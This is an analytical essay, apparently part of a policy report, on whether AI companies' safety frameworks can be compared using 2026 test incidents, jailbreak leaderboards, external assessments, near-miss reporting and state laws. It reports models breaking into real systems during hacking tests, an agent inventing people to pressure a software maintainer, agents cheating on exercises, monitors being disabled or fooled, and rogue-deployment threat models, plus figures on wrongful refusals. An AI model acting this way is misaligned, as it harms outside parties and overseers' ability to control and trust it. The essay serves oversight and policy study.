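OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which began on 23 July and found three incidents within a day. The company had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the Israeli firm that built the tests. In the most serious case, a model copied credentials and reached a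 database with several hundred rows of real data. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by then had noticed anything.

The first search missed some runs. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, according to its later assessment of the models' behavior.

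Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold when most of these tests took place. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes the goal of ensuring that its models "do not autonomously cause harm". That goal is broad enough to include a break-in, but it does not trigger any particular safeguard in a contractor's test. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic conceded that it had overlooked tests in its earlier security work, especially those run by third parties. It now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, state which targets are off limits, confirm that each task has a solution, and monitor runs as they happen.

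Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. After weeks of further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It admitted it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote. Anyone who classified the case as a misconfiguration in July would have missed the models' recklessness.

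Google's case was very similar, but the public learned of it differently. Gemini guessed a password at one real company and used login details it found online to enter systems at two others. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed this after a Wall Street Journal article. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google had notified the authorities but thought it did not need to tell the public, because its safety checks had worked as intended. Using a few guessed or leaked passwords would probably not have reached Google's cyber threshold, which is based on expected harm.

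The accounts differ on who discovered Google's incidents. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Google learned of them from Irregular in late July. NDTV Profit's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During An AI Security Test* reports that Google's Heather Adkins said they came to light during the test itself. If Google learned of the break-ins from Irregular two months after they happened, its own monitoring had failed to flag them.

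Meta also disclosed an incident in one of Irregular's tests, but said its model had neither escaped a secure environment nor carried out an advanced attack. When METR compared the frameworks in December 2025, Meta's did not list loss of control among its threats. Some reports link OpenAI to Irregular, but OpenAI describes the Hugging Face case as an internal test, so either OpenAI had a separate incident or journalists have merged different events.

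In another case, Anthropic did not fully apply a safeguard that its framework required. The company first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing Anthropic's August risk report, that the filters did not run on those chats until April 2026. The safeguard worked well enough to deploy, but Anthropic did not apply it to part of its own traffic for eleven months.

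### Can the incidents rank the frameworks?

A company that reports few incidents may have looked at fewer runs or looked less carefully. Anthropic would look worse than Google on a simple count, with four incidents in cyber tests and the contractor gap, but it also described the largest search. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

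Anthropic is unusual in publishing totals, but they do not give a usable rate. Its first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about 4 in 100,000. After the wider search, the total was seven runs out of 481 million transcripts, or about 1.5 in 100 million. The rate fell almost 3,000-fold even though Anthropic had found one more incident, because most of the added transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had an open connection and no proper way to finish its task. Greg Casar, a member of the U.S. Congress, asked Anthropic which models, dates and types of test the 141,006 runs covered. Casar (2026) complained in a second letter that Anthropic had not fully answered. Anthropic had also not addressed his question about how often its models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year.

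Public databases add their own errors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that uses AI to write its summaries. It has two entries for Anthropic's first three break-ins: *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests*, dated 30 July, and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, dated 1 September. A researcher who counted entries would count the same events twice, and a company that stayed quiet might not appear.

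Doctors and patients can report suspected drug side effects voluntarily, but nobody knows how many cases go unreported. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that, under official guidance, companies should not use these reporting rates to classify how common a side effect is. Such reports, like reports of AI incidents so far, are good for discovering that a product may cause a problem but bad for determining whether it causes more problems than another product.

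The shared contractor makes comparing the frameworks even harder. In a statement quoted by TechRadar, Irregular called the Google case the "same issue" that companies had already reported. The same mistake in a supplier's test environment therefore exposed companies whose frameworks treat cyber risk quite differently, and neither Google's approach nor Anthropic's prevented the break-ins. Because the failures were not independent, the three cases are not three separate pieces of evidence about the companies' policies.

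A shared flaw could in principle help compare the models, since it put several companies' products in a similar situation. Google says that Gemini stopped by itself in all three cases, while Claude Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs after recognising that its target was real. But three cases are too few to show that Gemini usually stops. If it fails to stop in a fraction q of such cases, the chance that it stops three times running is (1 − q)³. This is 5% when q is 63%, so even a model that usually carried on could have stopped all three times.

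One of Anthropic's research models stopped attacking once it realised that a target was real, and in July the company took some comfort from this. When staff later restarted the model from points in the same run, it kept attacking in most of the repeats. Anthropic now thinks the original decision to stop may have been luck. Even a reliable difference between models would reflect the models and their training, and no one has traced such a difference to a rule in a framework.

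### A gap they have in common

We can learn more from the incidents about what the frameworks share than about how they differ. Under all of them, companies add stronger safeguards after testing a model, and testers often remove its ordinary safeguards to see its full abilities. So companies do some of their most dangerous work with the least protection, before they know what the model can do. METR credited the frameworks of seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, with tests of this kind.

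When OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround its public product, which it had left out of the original test, it found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Companies shouldn't always test with these safeguards on, because the results would then understate what a thief with a stolen model could do. The test environment therefore needs protection of its own. The usual thresholds don't provide it, because they become relevant only after someone has seen the results.

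Both companies also found that tasks without a proper solution were part of the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with each other during the incident were among those 198. Anthropic reports that training on impossible tasks contributes to bad behaviour, and it had never tested how its models behave in an exercise that has no valid answer and mixes signs of reality with signs of simulation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second International AI Safety Report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may therefore hide dangerous abilities. In Anthropic's cases, the models instead mistook the real world for a test.

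A regulator can learn from one well-documented failure, without comparing companies, that a framework can leave dangerous tests unprotected. It is less clear whether a rule about test environments would prevent the next incident, because OpenAI had validated its sandbox beforehand and its models still got out by using flaws that no one knew about.

### How nuclear engineers and pilots learn from near misses

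Other industries learn a great deal from failures that did not lead to accidents. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has looked for precursors to reactor accidents since 1979. Plant operators must report certain failures, and analysts then estimate how likely each was to lead to reactor core damage. They use a model of the plant that lists the ways an accident can unfold and the equipment that should stop it. An event counts as a precursor if the estimated chance of core damage was at least one in a million.

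The calculation shows why this works better than counting accidents. Say that a pump fails, and that two independent backup systems each have a one in a hundred chance of failing when needed. The chance of core damage was then 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000. If there are ten such events in 1,000 reactor-years, the estimated risk is:

10 × 0.0001 ÷ 1,000 = one in a million per reactor-year

The rule of three, applied to a clean record alone, would only give an upper limit of 3 in 1,000, which is 3,000 times higher than 1 in a million. The extra precision comes from knowing the plant. Engineers can test pumps and valves many times, they know how many reactors were running, and the law requires operators to report.

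Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI catastrophe unfolds. Suppose we count ten break-ins in 2026, as a round number, across twelve developers. If each had a one in a hundred chance of becoming a catastrophe, the estimated risk would be about 0.8% a year per developer. If the chance was one in a million, the estimate would also be about one in a million. We can't choose between those figures from the incidents alone, because none of the models was trying to cause mass harm and it is unclear which further failures would have been needed for a catastrophe to happen.

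The safeguards may also fail together, which makes multiplying their failure rates misleading. If two safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, but the second fails half the time when the first has failed, both fail one time in 200 instead of the one in 10,000 that multiplying would give. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the 2026 incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the worst case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was only a simulation. Still, restarting a recorded run many times to see how often it ends badly is a first step towards the kind of estimate nuclear analysts make.

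Aviation relies less on calculation and more on people's willingness to report mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner hit a ridge near Washington, D.C., after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ridge. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to pass on such warnings. NASA runs it instead of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, and staff remove names from the reports. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

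NASA cautions against using these reports to calculate how often a problem occurs, because they are voluntary. They are valuable because they reveal hazards that one crew has met and others soon will. Airlines can calculate rates from other sources, including recorded flight data and the number of flights.

The AI incidents of 2026 resemble the situation before 1976. Anthropic's first break-in happened in January and Google's in May, but Irregular did not tell all the affected companies until late July. If someone had noticed the January case and warned the other customers, they would probably have checked their connections before the later tests. OpenAI's public announcement served as such a warning, and Anthropic found three incidents of its own within three days. Google's silence gave other companies no warning, though a company that expects headlines and lawsuits has good reason to stay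 quiet.

### Reports required by law

California's Senate Bill 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. But the definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, theft or loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and, outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in during a hacking test that injured nobody might well fall outside this definition, and so might a failure to run filters on contractors' chats.

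Reports under the law may therefore leave out the near misses that would be most useful. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California will have to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and that officials still have to decide how to triage it. The state's first annual summary of incident reports is not due until 2027. It will be anonymised and aggregated, so even if it covers many incidents, outside researchers will not be able to match them to the reporting companies' frameworks.

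## What have tests across several companies shown?

Reported incidents are hard to compare because each company looks for its own. If one outside tester examines several companies in the same way, differences in the results can't come from one company looking harder than another. But the companies also have different models, staff, budgets and customers, so their results could still differ for reasons other than their safety frameworks.

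### METR's assessment of four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each what it could disclose, and published one report on all four.

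METR's *Progress Report* (2026) groups its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To test agents' means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It reported that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. On opportunity, it found that the companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality and could miss it if someone disabled or fooled them.

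METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected larger and more durable deployments to become much more plausible within months.

METR's report is probably the most thorough outside assessment of several developers so far, but a regulator can learn almost nothing from it about which developer's rules work better. METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The companies could redact or anonymise non-public information, and METR disclosed this only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and left. METR admits that it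 sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

The companies could not veto the public report, which METR calls an improvement on earlier arrangements, and they saw a draft only a week before publication. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts model access and free usage from companies and still depends on their goodwill. One reader commented under the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

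Google DeepMind's framework covered misalignment, while Meta's did not cover loss of control. The joint verdict on all four companies is not evidence that this difference was unimportant, because METR deliberately did not compare the companies.

METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026, but by 5 November it had instead published several reviews of single companies. It came closest to repeating a procedure when it tested the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitors in the spring, and two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's in the autumn. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. At Anthropic, the researcher disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also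 covered the researcher's notes. The results are a poor basis for ranking the two companies because the tests took place about seven months apart with different numbers of testers, and the first covered only some of Anthropic's monitors.

METR also spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of a public index of model capabilities. The result would therefore be hard to compare with a rival's. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying of the published version, "We redacted a lot". He accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details could help others go faster.

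### How hard is it to break a safeguard?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has compared the strength of companies' safeguards more directly. Its staff pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of malicious requests. They record how much expert time it takes to find one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says its staff had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested.

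The effort needed to bypass safeguards has increased in some cases. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method for getting one system to answer questions about biological misuse. Doing the same with a system released six months later took more than 7 hours and a new kind of attack. The UK government summarised this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". But AISI does not name the two systems, so readers can't tell whether one company improved or two companies differed all along.

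AISI also found that some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks. More capable models were not much harder to break. Scores on a science test, used as a measure of capability, explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attacks. AISI thinks the differences usually depend on how much effort and money a company has put into its defences and which of its systems it chooses to protect best.

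In April 2026, AISI tested the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, so the six-hour figure describes the earlier version. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that AISI could not check whether the final version worked, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that it did. The Decoder attributes this to a configuration problem in the version AISI received.

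The expert hours needed to break a safeguard can also change as attack tools improve. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert with such a tool may need far less time, so a safeguard that took seven hours to break in 2025 might take less today, even if nobody had changed it.

FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, has published a comparison that names the models it tested. In July 2026 it combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks, and ran them all against four leading models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if the attack succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. The table gives the figures from *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*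 (2026).

| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Found by 1,000 random attacks | Found by 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | $278 | 18 | 231 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | More than $14,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | More than $14,200 | 0 | 0 |

These results are the best available evidence of a real difference between companies' safeguards. The attacks were the same, and chance is very unlikely to explain such a large gap. The results also show how much an attacker's skill matters. Per attack tried, the expert-guided search was about 12 times as productive as the random one against Grok and about 26 times as productive against Gemini.

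By the rule of three, no successes in 1,000 random attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.3%, or one attack in about 330. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) acknowledges that its ranking does not certify any model as secure, and FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back. AISI's record suggests that a determined expert would eventually get past the safeguards of both of the stronger models. The ranking also measures only resistance to attack, so a model that refused every request would rank first.

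### Tests with the filters switched off

Many tests of several companies' models don't compare safeguards, because the testers first remove them to see a model's full abilities. The best-known example is a set of runs at AISI in July 2026, which went wrong.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which seven models tried to hack into two simulated computer networks so that AISI could compare the networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure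 the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About 21% of Mythos 5's runs included an unsanctioned action, compared with 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The runs were not independent, so this gap is weaker evidence of a difference between the models than the one-in-fifty probability of it arising by chance in independent runs would suggest. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI says that most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules,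 and AISI does not say in its summary how many of those runs involved each model.

Even a perfectly run version of this test would compare the models and not the companies' safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's classifiers were off, so the test measured only the behaviour each company had trained into its model. That is worth knowing, especially since companies also run models without classifiers in their own tests, but a regulator can't use it to decide which safeguards to require.

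Anthropic's model took most of the unsanctioned actions in July, but its models cheated less than OpenAI's in a different AISI test. The Decoder reports that AISI checked how often five models broke the rules of hacking exercises, for example by taking a forbidden shortcut. OpenAI's three models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, and Anthropic's two in 7.8% and 9.1%. These differences are modest. If each model had 475 runs, as GPT-5.4 did, the gap between the two companies' closest results, 11.4% and 9.1%, could easily be chance.

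Models from a single company can differ even more. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, December 2026) reported on a simulated company network that AISI had built without planting any weaknesses. With their safeguards disabled, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, and its older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Differences between companies' frameworks cannot explain this gap between OpenAI's own models.

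In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models as well as on their own models. They published the results in August. Each set of tests therefore applied one procedure to two companies' models, although the tester was also one of the competitors.

In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic researchers Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) used an AI agent to hold thousands of simulated conversations with both companies' models. They had Claude score the results, usually without identifying the model being graded. They found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with harmful tasks such as planning a terrorist attack, usually after only a direct request. OpenAI's framework applied to all three of its models,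 yet they differed more from each other than o3 did from the best of Anthropic's.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models kept hidden instructions secret about as well as o3 or slightly better, but were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. One of the tests reused prompts that OpenAI staff had developed to attack OpenAI's models. OpenAI noted that this gave Claude an advantage, because the prompts had not been written to exploit Claude's weaknesses.

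Both companies had relaxed some of the filters outside the models, and both warned against precise comparisons. Bowman and colleagues add that the scores depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts, so the absolute values mean nothing. The exchange helped find problems that a company had missed in its own models, but it was not designed to test either company's framework and can't be used for that now.

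METR was also cautious about results of this kind. When it assessed the four companies, it gave little weight to tests of models' inclinations or staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, and more to what agents had done in real use.

### What do the safeguards cost?

Tests across companies provide better evidence about whether safeguards are feasible than about what they cost. Two companies have safeguards on public products that withstood 1,500 attacks each, which makes it hard for a competitor to argue that this level of protection is impractical. FAR.AI wrote a minimum standard using only defences that developers already run in their products. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a known remedy, but that the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment.

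A regulator would particularly want to know how much extra computing power the safeguards use, how many legitimate requests the filters block, and how long the safeguards delay a product's release, if at all. There is little evidence on any of these, and some of the figures that look relevant measure something else.

| Cost | Company | Available figure | Why it is a poor measure of misuse filters |
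|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | OpenAI | About 20% extra | It covers monitoring of the company's own agents |
| Computing power | Anthropic | "Reasonable", with no number | Anthropic is judging its own policy |
| Wrongful refusals | OpenAI (o3) | About 4% of extreme test cases | Testers had relaxed the filters, so it reflects the model |
| Wrongful refusals | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4) | Under 1% of the same cases | The same |
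| Release delay | OpenAI (GPT-5.6) | A couple of weeks expected | The US government asked for it |

The refusal figures come from Bowman and colleagues, who used extreme scenarios to provoke mistakes, so ordinary customers would probably see far fewer refusals. In OpenAI's half of the exchange, Claude models refused a much larger share of questions, up to 70% in a test of factual accuracy. These refusals were unrelated to misuse, since the models declined to answer when they were unsure of the facts.

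Release delays are just as hard to interpret. According to *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026), the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public in June 2026 because of concerns about cyberattacks, which had already blocked Anthropic's Fable. The delay was reportedly also partly because officials were still building their own testing process. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks after a limited preview. FAR.AI mentions one company that postponed a launch until its biological and cyber safeguards were ready, but doesn't name the company or say how long the delay lasted.

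Wrongful refusals deserve more attention than they get, because when dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate filter blocks mostly harmless ones. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others will stop 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the company tightens the filter to catch 99%, and wrongful blocks rise to 1%, it will stop four more dangerous requests and about 90,000 more harmless ones. A rule that sets only a minimum strength for safeguards would not limit wrongful refusals, which affect biologists and security researchers more than most people.

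Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, describe the same tension in cybersecurity, where the coding skills that customers pay for are also useful to attackers. Anthropic's tiered access, which loosens restrictions for verified defenders, is one way to reduce this tension, but it requires someone to verify the defenders.

The cost relative to a company's computing bill also depends on the company's size. If filters add 20% to the bill and cost $20 million to develop, a company with a $2 billion bill would pay 21% more in the year it builds them, while a company with a $50 million bill would pay 60% more. Even exact figures from Anthropic or OpenAI would therefore be a poor guide to what a rule would cost a smaller developer, unless that developer could buy or copy the filters.

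### Can anyone trace the results to the frameworks?

FAR.AI's ranking does not match the frameworks well. In METR's December 2025 comparison, Google DeepMind's framework was as complete as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and xAI's was less complete. Yet Gemini's result was much closer to Grok's than to those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all adopted stronger safeguards in 2025 when they could not rule out that their new models would help people make biological weapons. The three companies made much the same decision under similar rules, but their safeguards still differed greatly in strength a year later. The $278 jailbreak may not have been for biology, so this does not show that Google's biological safeguards were weak.

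OpenAI's framework has a cybersecurity threshold and Anthropic's does not, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. The threshold may still have made a difference that this test could not detect, since the result would be "more than $14,200" whether a safeguard would cost $15,000 or $1 million to break.

The most promising evidence that frameworks matter comes from comparing different kinds of request within one company, because the staff and overall budget are then the same. AISI found that a single model took much more expert time to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other malicious requests. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of AISI's staff, gives the times as about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for the other requests. The leading frameworks require safeguards against biological misuse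 but not against most other harmful content, so we would expect this difference if companies put their effort where their rules required it.

There are at least two other explanations. AISI points out that a topic with few legitimate uses is easier to block without losing useful answers. Companies might also have protected against biological weapons first even if they had no frameworks, since few things would damage them more than helping someone make such a weapon.

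AISI's explanation is that companies with stronger safeguards put more effort into them. A framework could still strengthen safeguards by making a company spend more on them, and Anthropic credits its policy for its classifiers. Suppose that a policy raises a company's spending on safeguards from $10 million to $30 million, and that each extra $10 million adds two hours to the time an expert needs to break them, so the policy adds four hours. An evaluator who compared only companies that spent $30 million would find no difference between those with the policy and those without it, and would wrongly conclude that the policy did nothing.

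An evaluator could just as easily make the opposite mistake and credit a strict framework for the effects of heavy spending on safeguards, if the company's caution led to both. To separate the two cases, the evaluator would need to know what each company spent before and after it adopted its framework, and what else changed at the time. None of the tests described here collected that information, so none of their results can be confidently attributed to a framework.

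### From jailbreaks to catastrophes

The time or money needed to break a safeguard is a proxy outcome, a stand-in for the risk of catastrophe that can be measured now. To cause a catastrophe with a model, a person has to get past its safeguards, receive accurate and usable information, and carry out the plan without being stopped. Jailbreak tests measure only the first step. AISI warns that a model's willingness to answer "may not be indicative of risk", because the answer might be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

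Strong safeguards also stop the least dangerous attackers first. Suppose 100 people a year try to misuse a model. Ninety-five are casual, each with a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and five are determined, each with a one in 1,000 chance. If a stronger filter makes all of the casual attackers give up but none of the determined ones, it stops 95% of the attackers but reduces the risk by only 16%, because the remaining five accounted for most of it. This example probably understates the filter's benefit, because a determined attacker who needs seven hours of suspicious requests gives the company more chances to notice and ban the account than one who needs ten minutes.

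FAR.AI argues that because attackers can switch models, safety depends on the least protected model that people can reach. This is true only if that model is as useful to attackers as the better protected ones. If it is, Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards would have achieved little as long as Grok's cost $58 to break.

AISI says the benefit of strong safeguards is extra time for governments and companies to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. The amount of time depends largely on open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards. AISI found in 2026 that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, even a perfect filter on a closed model would delay the spread of a given cyber ability by only about four to seven months. That delay could still help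 people who need to fix vulnerable software.

Measuring the risk from models that act against their developers' wishes requires different proxies, and the current ones conflict, as AISI's two rankings of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models illustrate. METR avoided some of this difficulty by asking whether agents could sustain a rogue deployment at all, rather than how often they misbehaved. If they can't, the risk from this source is low regardless of the company's framework. METR warned at the time, though, that this conclusion would become less safe to rely on within months.

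Tests can also lose their value once companies aim for a good score. A developer could block the 60 public techniques on FAR.AI's list without making its safeguards much harder to break by other means, which is presumably one reason FAR.AI withheld some attacks.

Jailbreak tests are therefore most useful to a regulator for identifying poor safeguards. If an outsider can break a model's protection against weapons requests for $58, that protection will not stop a serious attacker, and a rule could reasonably require stronger protection. When two models both pass the test, the regulator learns little about which is less likely to contribute to a catastrophe, and nothing about the risk that someone steals their weights.

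## Have lawmakers learned from the differences or copied what was common?

If the frameworks work as experiments, lawmakers who drew on them should have compared what the companies tried and chosen the rules that worked better. The dates make this unlikely. Anthropic switched on its weapons safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI added its own in July. New York's legislature passed its frontier AI bill in June 2025, and California's governor signed one in September. Illinois had approved a third by June 2026, before that summer's break-ins became public. Lawmakers could read the frameworks but had almost no record of how well they worked.

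### What four sets of rules took from the frameworks

The fullest comparison of the rules is *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. It compares six American state bills with the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a model law that Anthropic offered to legislators. Four duties appear in all nine documents: a developer must write a safety framework, assess the risks of its models, take measures to reduce those risks, and publish the framework, which it may redact or summarise. All but Anthropic's proposal also include security measures, such as protection for model weights.

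The companies hardly disagreed about these duties. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison included deployment safeguards, and eleven included protections for model weights. To see whether lawmakers chose between alternatives, we have to look at where the companies differed.

| Rules | Point on which companies differed | What the rules do about it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation of models | Require it, unless the model resembles one already considered safe or the company cannot find qualified experts |
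| EU Code of Practice | Manipulation as a tracked risk | Include it |
| California's SB 53 | Outside evaluation | Require companies to disclose whether they used it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Outside evaluation | Require companies to disclose whether they used it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Withholding a model that is too risky | Nothing, as the final text leaves out a duty that an earlier version contained |
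| Illinois's SB 315 | Outside evaluation | Require it |

The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful models four broadly worded duties. The Code, which is not a law, spells out what those duties involve for companies that choose to sign it. The state laws are binding but take effect in stages. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, RAISE follows in January 2027, and Illinois's outside checks begin in 2028, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

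Europe and Illinois both favored outside checks. Tam describes the Illinois duty as an annual independent audit of compliance, which closely resembles the yearly outside check in Anthropic's policy. Few other developers had gone that far, but nobody had shown that the check made Anthropic's models safer than those of companies without one. In Europe, companies argued that outside evaluation went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". His argument is about conflicts of interest and doesn't depend on any company having tried outside evaluation.

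CSIS does not mention any drafter of the four sets of rules who cited evidence that a company's rule had reduced risk. But CSIS concentrates on the texts and the politics around them, so it may have left out such evidence, for example if a legislator cited it in a hearing.

California came closest to basing its law on evidence. After vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* to inform later legislation. The report, published in June 2025, suggested outside evaluations and whistleblower protections. In July, legislators amended SB 53 to require companies to hire an outside evaluator, but removed the requirement before the final vote after companies objected. The final law kept the whistleblower protections, which CSIS describes as widely accepted and cheap.

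### How SB 53 keeps the companies' rules different

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each company sets its own capability thresholds, tests and safeguards. OpenAI can define a dangerous cyber model by what the model can do, while Google DeepMind can define one by how much harm it would add.

The law does fix the scale of harm that every company's framework must address, which makes the frameworks easier to compare. Its billion-dollar threshold for damage is less than a hundredth of the one in OpenAI's voluntary framework, so OpenAI now has to consider much smaller disasters.

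The duty to follow the framework should also bring companies' practice closer to their written commitments, which a regulator needs before comparing companies. But it gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose company A promises to run a named set of tests at least 30 days before every release, and company B promises to test "as appropriate". If both skip testing before a rushed launch, A has clearly broken the law and B may not have. A careful lawyer would advise A to copy B's wording. Anthropic's legal compliance document is less specific than its voluntary policy, as we would expect if companies are responding to this incentive. The law therefore preserves differences between companies but may make them harder to identify.

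SB 53 also applies to few companies, because it covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS found only three models above the computing threshold, all from OpenAI and xAI. That count is probably too low, since it omits Anthropic, which published a compliance document because of the law, but the number of covered companies is still small.

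### Why did the modest bills pass?

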